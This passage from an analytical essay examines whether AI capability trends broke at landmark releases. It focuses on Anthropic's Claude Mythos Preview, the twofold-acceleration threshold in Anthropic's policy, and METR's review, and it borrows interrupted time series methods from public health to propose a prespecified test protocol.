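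Another of Anthropic's checks comes closer to Andrews's test for a break at the end of a series. For each past release, Anthropic refitted the index using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at release. That is the right question, but the card gives no figures for the result. The series is also very short for such a test. If just one of the eight earlier models had missed its trend by as much as Mythos Preview did, the p-value would be 1/8, or 12.5%, and the first two or three models have too little history before them to count. And because Anthropic can repeat the measurement at every release, scatter alone will eventually produce a high ratio.

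Anthropic acknowledged that its trend line had few data points and that it did not know whether the change in slope would continue with future models.

### Human research as the proposed cause

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the bend, and gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that it could identify the advances behind the gains. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research details were sensitive, but it gave some outside reviewers more information. METR and Epoch AI both tested the model before release, but tests of a finished model can't show who did the research behind it.

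This explanation could have provided an independent date for the break, since Anthropic presumably knows when it adopted each new method. But outsiders can't check the date or the size of the effect. A discovery that a developer applies once would also suggest a jump rather than a lasting change in slope.

Anthropic also pointed out that whatever sped up the work on Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend contains no information about how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on the next one. The argument is sound, but it also means the slope could not show that Mythos Preview was safely below the threshold.

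A staff survey supplied the third argument. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, so that

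speed-up = uplift^ε,

then a twofold speed-up from a 40-fold uplift means that ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a true fourfold uplift would speed up progress by about 1.75, which makes ε about 0.4. On his numbers, an uplift of less than sixfold is enough for a doubling. How close Anthropic was to its own threshold in April therefore depended heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

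Estimates of the uplift are no more certain. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. If the speed of progress is proportional to output raised to a power between 0.19 and 0.4, doubling output would speed up progress by only 14% to 32%.

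Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted a selection bias, because it checked only claims that credited the model and would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

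In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier case of the same kind, finding that the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which predated Mythos Preview, did not adequately support its conclusion. The problems included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic also relied on unpublished evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The April card was more open about its method, but its main causal evidence was still private.

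### Why Opus 4.7 did not change the ratio

Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the pre-Mythos line, which is within the normal scatter. It had no effect on the estimated slope after the break, because the ratio uses only models that set a new record and Opus 4.7 scored about 4.5 points below Mythos Preview.

In any frontier series, a large jump prevents later models that are merely on trend from setting records for a while. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend would take about five months to climb 5.8 points, so no on-trend model could have set a record until about 10 September 2026. An analyst could therefore have learned nothing from finding only points above the old trend in August.

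Opus 4.7 shows that not every new Anthropic model had left the old trend, which fits a jump specific to Mythos Preview better than a general speed-up. But Anthropic staff first used Mythos Preview less than two months before Opus 4.7's release, when most of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably complete, so Opus 4.7 can't show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

The next models to beat Mythos Preview would be a better test, since a jump predicts that they climb from the new level at the old rate. One early reading looked like that. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that an unreleased system called Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of the released Claude Mythos 5. That is little more than a month of progress at the old rate, and Anthropic said that it was not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. (Thezvi suspects that the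 score is too low, because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and may not have given it the usual range of general skills.)

Anthropic's later estimates were higher. In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, but thezvi puts the overall speed-up in that card at 1.5 or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 from the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

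### METR's assessment

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied the pace of progress from inside Anthropic. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and about 15 interviews with staff. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was similar but less certain. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

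The break in this comparison comes in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview and a month before the earlier of the two breaks in the table above. The longer stretch of data after the break makes the estimate depend less on any one release, but it still includes the jump. By rough arithmetic, a year at the old rate adds 13.6 points, and a jump of 5.8 brings the total to 19.4, or 1.4 times the usual amount. The effect on a fitted line is larger because Mythos Preview arrived almost exactly in the middle of METR's year. In a separate line fitted to evenly spaced models, a jump in the middle adds one and a half times its height to the yearly slope, which gives a ratio of 1.6 even if the underlying pace never changed.

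A single jump could explain most of the 1.7 ratio in the Haiku card, but it would be harder for one to produce a ratio of 1.9. The difference between the two estimates comes from models the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a step at Mythos Preview and no change in pace afterwards, but that the internal models rule this out. He may be right, though his case then depends on two or three points at the end of the series, where the AECI has had too few hard benchmarks, and Anthropic says Model 2 added very little.

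Dates may also be a problem, because an unreleased model has no release date, only the date when its training ended or staff began to use it. If an analyst plots older models at release and the newest ones at the end of training, the last points shift left and the line gets steeper. For Mythos Preview, the gap between internal use and announcement was six weeks. Over a one-year comparison, a shift of that size turns a true ratio of 1.7 into 1.9. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of date for every model.

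The choice of baseline matters about as much. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also gave reasons its estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

### What METR could say about the cause

METR attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Infobae gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, was not responsible. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

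That is consistent with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because human discoveries could have started the bend and AI assistance could have sustained it later in 2026. Similarly, GPUs might have started the steep rise in compute, and larger budgets might have continued it. If so, the cause of a trend when it breaks can differ from its cause a year later, and attributing the whole period to one cause will be wrong for part of it.

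The public evidence for the 80% is thin. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even taken at face value, a 12-fold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 with the exponent implied by Anthropic's April estimate, or 2.7 with Greenblatt's. Only the second figure is large enough to explain METR's 1.9.

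METR had better evidence than the polls but could not publish it. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company redact any non-public information, and METR said Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

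Outsiders are nevertheless in a stronger position than in April, when Anthropic chose the index, the breaks and the explanation, and published its own verdict. By November METR had reviewed the internal data and publicly disagreed with Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's statement that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. Future reviews may be easier to check. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

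### A twofold threshold written in advance

Anthropic's policy gives two ways for a model to cross the threshold for automated research. The first is being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, such as a doubling, for reasons related to the automation of AI research. Anthropic also describes this as compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic wrote this rule before any data from after April 2026 existed.

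The prediction specifies the size and cause of the break in advance, while analysts of AlexNet and o1 left both open until they had seen the chart. The specified size is twofold, so nobody can later present a 20% change as the predicted break. A doubling that comes from more staff or more computing power does not count because it has the wrong cause.

Anthropic's decision in April depended on the clause about the cause. Anthropic uses the slope ratio mainly to rule out acceleration, because if the AECI shows no speed-up, AI can't be causing one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, which could not rule out a doubling. Anthropic therefore relied on its judgement that its model was nowhere near replacing senior researchers, and on interviews that only a few outsiders could examine.

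By November, whether the speed-up was large enough also depended on how the policy was interpreted. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it contributes 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone produces a speed-up of about 1.7. The total would have to be 2.25 for AI's part to reach 2, so on this strict reading METR's central estimate falls short of the threshold. But the policy gives a doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

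The rule does not fix a break date, and the April card's method makes this worse by moving the break forward with each release. If the pace doubles permanently and Anthropic sets a new record every three months, the later line never covers more than nine months, because the break is always at one of the last three models before the newest. After two years, most of the recent models on the earlier line are from the fast period, and the ratio drifts back towards 1 even though progress is still twice as fast as before. METR's fixed baseline avoids that drift, but October 2025 became the dividing line only after Mythos Preview's scores were known, so it was not prespecified either.

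The April wording is also unclear about how long a doubling has to last. "Two years into one" suggests a full year, which would have excluded Mythos Preview's first two months, however steep the trend was. METR's comparison covers one year, but half of that year came before the jump, and total progress over a year can double even if the pace was not doubled throughout.

Analysts can also choose which version of the index to use. The Mythos Preview card gives the slope up to Opus 4.6 as 15.7 points a year, while the Opus 4.7 card, published nine days later, gives it as 13.6. Dividing by the lower figure raises any speed-up ratio by 15%, for example from 1.75 to 2.0. Anthropic could remove this choice by freezing one version of the AECI and rescoring every later model on it, although a frozen index would gradually run out of benchmarks hard enough for new models.

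McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress, including where it stands against its policy. To compare that pace with the threshold, Anthropic will have to choose a baseline, a duration and a version of the index after it has seen all the scores.

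## When a causal story justifies a break date

Of the six cases, Anthropic's threshold comes closest to a prediction made in advance. This is how they compare:

| Landmark | Searched date (interval) | Cause measured separately? | Change the story predicts | Rival explanations | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1929; oil shock of October 1973 | No agreed date; one productivity series breaks in 1992–96 | Oil price, yes; crash, doubtful | Level shift in 1929, slope change in 1973 | Other oil shocks; long but temporary slumps | US slowdown began before the embargo, Europe's around 1980 |
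| AlexNet, September 2012 | No formal search; fitted lines cross in 2008–09 | No | GPUs: jump. Budgets: slope | Earlier GPU work; more chips per run | Compute kept growing over fourfold a year |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | Start of 2018, a slowdown (October 2016 to August 2019) | No | Jump for some models | Sorting by height; one unusual project | Epoch AI dropped the separate era in 2024 |
| o1 on the ECI, September 2024 | 8 April 2024 (March 2023 to August 2024) | No | Long reasoning: jump. More reinforcement learning: slope | End of GPT-4's lead; more data; inference compute | About 14 points a year until June 2026 |
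| o1 on METR's time horizon | October 2024, or late April 2024 (early 2023 to mid-May 2024) | No | As on the ECI | Earlier reinforcement learning; new task suite | Doubling roughly every four months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None; Anthropic tried three dates | Yes, but unpublished | Discovery: jump. AI-assisted research: slope | Too few hard benchmarks; slow baseline | 1.9 times the earlier pace (1.5 to 2.8) |

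In every AI case except AlphaGo, the usual explanation combines a one-off change with a growing input. The one-off changes, which are long reasoning, a research discovery and the switch to GPUs, can be dated fairly well, but each would produce only a jump. A lasting change in slope requires something that keeps growing, such as budgets, reinforcement learning or AI assistance, and nobody has published a start date for any of these. Analysts have tended to take the date from the one-off change and the slope from the growing input.

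### What the story has to supply

Economists never settled whether a date like October 1973 deserves the lower critical value for a date fixed in advance. A reasonable rule is that it does if the causal story could have pointed to a different date from the one on the chart. That requires five things:

1. A date for the cause from its own measurements, with a rule for which reading counts as the start. The oil price jumped once in 1973, but the history of GPU training offers starting dates from 2007 to 2012.
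2. The longest acceptable lag between cause and effect. An analyst who allows a year has to search that year. In a ten-year series without a trend, this raises the critical value from 3.84 to 5.65.
3. The form and the sign of the change. AlphaGo's story was about a burst of spending, and the search found a slowdown.
4. At least one series that should not move. If reinforcement learning on checkable answers caused the 2024 speed-up, progress on work that only people can judge should have kept its old pace.
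5. Other events near the date, and what would tell them apart. Alibaba released a much better ordinary model one week after o1-preview.

| Case | Cause dated separately | Lag | Form and sign | Series that should not move | Rival events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 crash | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| 1973 oil shock | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| AlexNet | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
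| AlphaGo | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| o1, ECI | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| o1, METR | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Mythos Preview | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Some of these entries give more credit than the evidence strictly supports. Perron chose the form of each economic break after seeing the data. Epoch AI lists the changes that came with reasoning models but cannot separate them. It also explained the steady trend on WeirdML V2 only after finding it. For Mythos Preview, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but outsiders cannot check the evidence.

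Nobody stated a lag in any of the cases. Stating one is the easiest condition to meet, and without it almost any break can be attributed to some earlier event.

A causal story that met all five conditions would justify using a lower threshold, but it would not show that a trend broke.

### How health researchers test a known date

Public health researchers often know the date of a supposed cause exactly, because a law or programme took effect that day. Their usual method is interrupted time series analysis. They fit a trend to the data from before the date, extend it, and compare it with what happened next.

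Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, tell researchers to decide beforehand whether to expect a jump, a slope change or both, and after what delay. They discourage basing this choice on the outcome data, because that makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. Their example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Earlier evidence suggested the short-term heart risk from passive smoking fades quickly, so the original study assumed an immediate drop in admissions for acute coronary events. Admissions dropped by 11%. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome to test because the delay between exposure and disease is long and variable.

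The method uses the usual trend-break equation, with a level shift d and a slope change c that multiplies the time since the break, (t − T). The tutorial originally used t in place of (t − T), an error that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected in a corrigendum. With t alone, d measures the gap between the two lines at the start of the series. If a score jumps by 5 points two years in, and its slope increases by 8 points per year, the uncorrected equation gives d = 5 − 8·2 = −11, so an analyst who reads d as the size of the jump would mistake a 5-point rise for an 11-point drop.

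Scotland's baby boxes illustrate the method's checks. From August 2017 the Scottish government offered all expectant parents a box of infant supplies, with advice on matters such as tobacco smoke. *The health impact of Scotland's Baby Box Scheme* (McCabe, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2023) analysed 182,122 mother-infant pairs over 207 weeks, about half of them before the scheme. The share of infants exposed to smoke dropped by about 10% at ten days old (95% interval 5% to 14%), but did not drop at six to eight weeks old.

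They checked the date by repeating the analysis as if the scheme had begun 8, 16, 24 or 48 weeks earlier or later. If the scheme caused the drop, the estimated effect should shrink as the false date moves away from the real one. The result for infants passed this check. Smoke exposure among the infants' main carers had fallen by a similar amount, but the check did not clearly link that fall to the start of the scheme.

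McCabe and colleagues also used two comparison series, smoking at the mother's first antenatal appointment and smoking during pregnancy. Similar reporting errors could affect both series, but the box should not affect either. Smoking at the first appointment did not change noticeably. Smoking during pregnancy rose by 6%, which they judged spurious, partly because it moved in the opposite direction from the main result. They may be right, but a comparison series is less reassuring when it changes and the change has to be explained afterwards.

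They left out births in the week the scheme began, to separate the two periods cleanly. Some changes take much longer to phase in. Lopez Bernal, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Association between the 2012 Health and Social Care Act and specialist visits*, studied a reform that gave groups led by family doctors control of about two thirds of the health service budget in England. The new groups worked alongside the old bodies for a year, so the researchers excluded that year. They expected a gradual change, because referral patterns would shift as old contracts ran out.

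The study had predicted that specialist visits would decrease, so readers could see that the prediction was wrong. Growth in visits instead sped up by 1.1 percentage points a quarter, and by the end of 2015 visits were 12.7% above the old trend. Scotland, which did not have the reform, showed no such change. If the study had predicted only "a change", the same data would have seemed to confirm it. The study suggested that extra paperwork might have left doctors less time for patients, but it had not predicted this.

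### What carries over to a series of 10 to 20 models

Health researchers usually have many more observations. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* gives an example with 180 monthly points, 160 of them before the policy. The English study of specialist visits is closer in length to an AI series, with 8 quarters before the reform and 11 after the phase-in, but each quarter covers more than four million visits, so there is little random scatter. A point on an AI chart is one model, and Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

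Testing a break date against false dates works poorly for AI trends. Suppose a series has 15 models and the analyst wants at least three on each side of the break. There are only ten ways to split the series, so even if the real date gives the largest change, a simple ranking cannot produce a p-value below 10%. On the ECI, moving a hinge by five months, from April to September 2024, made the fit only a little worse. False dates can still expose a weak claim if a date two years away fits just as well, but they cannot show which of two neighbouring months is the right one.

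The check can be much sharper with monthly data, as in a study of alcohol pricing in Scotland. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, estimated that a minimum price reduced deaths caused entirely by alcohol by 13.4%. With a false date six months earlier, the estimate was 2.1%, and the interval included zero.

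Comparison series are more promising because they add information without needing more record-setting models. It is hard to find an equivalent of Scotland or England, since several leading laboratories released reasoning models within months of each other, but the dates did differ. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. If long reasoning causes a jump, each laboratory's series should jump at its own release date. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend this design for policies that different places introduce at different times.

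Health researchers can also check whether an effect reverses when a policy ends. Similarly, AI testers can switch off a reasoning model's long reasoning, where the developer allows it, to measure how much of the score comes from reasoning at length on each question. The effects of the training remain, so this cannot test the whole explanation.

A phase-in period is workable if it is short. Leaving out the first six months after o1-preview removes o1-mini and o1, two of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's September 2026 series. Leaving out a full year removes at least six, which is too many.

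Checking for changes in data collection takes little effort. The English study dropped its figures on specialist visits from before April 2010 because of a coding error. Analysts of AI progress can check whether a break coincides with a new test suite or a second round of data collection, as it did in OpenAI's compute chart.

### The case against insisting on a prespecified date

Nobody registered a test of training compute in 2012, and AI has only one history, so analysts can't look for AlexNet's effect in a second series. An analyst who accepted only prespecified breaks would have to ignore a rise in compute that ended nearly three million times above the old trend, a change so large that it hardly matters how anyone chose the date.

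Waiting for a proper test can also lead to large forecast errors. Suppose a quantity starts doubling every 89 days instead of every 196, the fastest and slowest of METR's January 2026 estimates of the time horizon's doubling time. It then grows 17-fold in a year. A forecaster who keeps to the old trend until the evidence is conclusive expects only 3.6-fold growth, which is too low by a factor of almost five.

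These are strong reasons to act before a break is well established, but they do not make a landmark date more accurate. A company that tightens its security because the pace of progress may have doubled needs a range of plausible growth rates and some idea of how harmful each mistake would be. It does not need to know whether the faster trend began in April or September.

Prespecification can also be useful when it is late or partial. Scotland's minimum price took effect in May 2018, and Wyper and colleagues didn't publish their analysis plan until 2022. The plan could still limit their choices in the analysis because the law had already fixed the date. Epoch AI had seen the capability scores before its April 2026 report, but it chose a six-month forecasting horizon in advance as its main measure. An analyst who cannot fix the date in advance can still fix the series, the form of the fit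 and the measure of success.

### Forecasting when the date is uncertain

The simplest alternative is to report the searched interval beside the landmark, along with the assumption behind it. For the ECI, a report would give the interval for the April 2024 hinge next to o1-preview's release date and add that a fit with a jump allows the later date. Readers can then see how much the break date depends on the form of the fit.

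A forecaster still has to decide how much data from before the break to use. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that discarding all of it is often a mistake. Old observations pull the estimate towards the old trend, but they also make it less noisy. If the break is small, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias.

In the simplest version, the forecaster estimates an average from n observations after the break. If λ is the size of the break divided by the size of the scatter, and the scatter stays the same, the best share of old observations in the sample is

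1 / (2·n·λ²)

as long as the result is below 1. Suppose that a forecaster has four quarterly growth rates from after a break, and that the break is half as large as the usual scatter. The share is 1/(2·4·0.25), or one half, so the forecaster should add four quarters from before the break. If the break is twice as large as the scatter, the share is 1/32, and the old data are not worth using.

In practice, the forecaster knows neither the size of the break nor its date. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore tried making a forecast from every permitted starting date and averaging them all. In simulations with 100 observations and a break after the 75th, they compared this with searching for the break and using only the data after it. These are the changes in squared forecast error, relative to a forecast from all the data:

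| True break | Search, then use only later data | Average over starting dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% higher | 3% higher |
| Small | 14% lower | 21% lower |
| Large | 60% lower | 44% lower |

Averaging does better than searching when the break is small and hard to locate, but worse when it is large, because the estimated date is then usually close to the true one. AI series are much shorter than these simulated ones, so their break dates are harder to locate and averaging is probably better except after very large breaks.

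A simple version averages the growth rates of METR's three trends from January 2026, which start in 2019, 2023 and 2024 and have doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days. The average is 2.9 doublings a year, or one every 125 days. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 at that rate gives a one-month time horizon in August 2027. The fastest trend gives February 2027 and the slowest gives July 2028. The forecaster should publish that range as well, because the average alone doesn't show that the trends' dates differ by almost a year and a half.

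A story can also be tested on series that nobody used to form it. WeirdML V2 came close to being such a test for reasoning models and showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. Naam uses records of real research work at OpenAI, which differ more from the original benchmarks but cover only June to October 2026. These records can help show whether a fast benchmark trend extends to ordinary work, but not whether anything changed in 2024, because testing for a break requires data from both sides of it.

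### A protocol for the next landmark

Suppose that in March 2027 a laboratory releases the first major model that keeps learning from its work after release, and many people expect progress to speed up as a result. On release day, before anyone has scores for later models, an analyst could publish the following plan:

1. *Cause and date.* The break date is the day of public release. Each quarter, the analyst records what share of new flagship models keep learning after release, using the developers' documentation.
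2. *Lag.* The effect should begin within three months. The analyst leaves out other models released in that time.
3. *Form and sign.* The ECI should rise at least 50% faster, at 21 points a year instead of 14. A jump alone does not count as faster progress.
4. *Main series.* The analyst uses the ECI, with the method and benchmarks frozen on release day. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to a new statistical model on 4 November 2026, so the version matters. Results from later versions go in a separate analysis.
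5. *Models.* Every numbered flagship release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind counts, whether or not it sets a record. Epoch AI used a similar list as a check in April 2026. All models enter at their public release dates.
6. *Comparison series.* Flagship models that do not keep learning should stay on the old trend.
7. *Rival events.* The analyst tracks training compute, spending on inference and other new training methods, and says in advance how large a change in each would make the result ambiguous.
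8. *Test.* The analyst fits separate lines before and after the date, so that a jump cannot pass for a change in slope. The new slope has to be higher than the old one at the 5% level in a one-sided test, with critical values from a bootstrap.

The remaining choice is when to run the test. The next table gives the chance that the test detects a true rise from 14 to 21 points a year. It assumes 13 earlier models, one new model every 1.75 months (the recent pace of record-setting reasoning models on the ECI), and independent scatter of 2 points around each line.

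| New models | Months from first to last | Standard error of the new slope, points a year | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 17% |
| 4 | 5 | 6.1 | 28% |
| 6 | 9 | 3.3 | 62% |
| 8 | 12 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 12 | 19 | 1.1 | Over 99% |

Eight models is a sensible minimum. With three or four, the test would miss a 50% acceleration most of the time, so a negative result would mean very little. Flagship models that set no records may scatter more widely. If the scatter is 3 points, eight models give only about a 60% chance of detecting that acceleration, and the analyst needs twelve. The analyst should therefore measure the scatter of past flagship releases first and fix the number of models on release day.

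The analyst also has to state in the plan what each outcome would mean. If the slope passes the test and the comparison models stay on the old trend, the results support the causal story, because they could have contradicted it. If the comparison models speed up as well, progress has accelerated but the new method is probably not the main reason. If there is a jump and no clear change in slope, the analyst forecasts from the new level at the old rate.

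Until the eighth model is released, the analyst publishes an average of forecasts from several starting dates and does not announce a break. If scores on more than half of the frozen benchmarks exceed 95% before then, the analyst reports that the index can no longer measure the change. If fewer than eight models come out within two years, the analyst publishes the estimated slope with its interval and does not conclude whether a break occurred.
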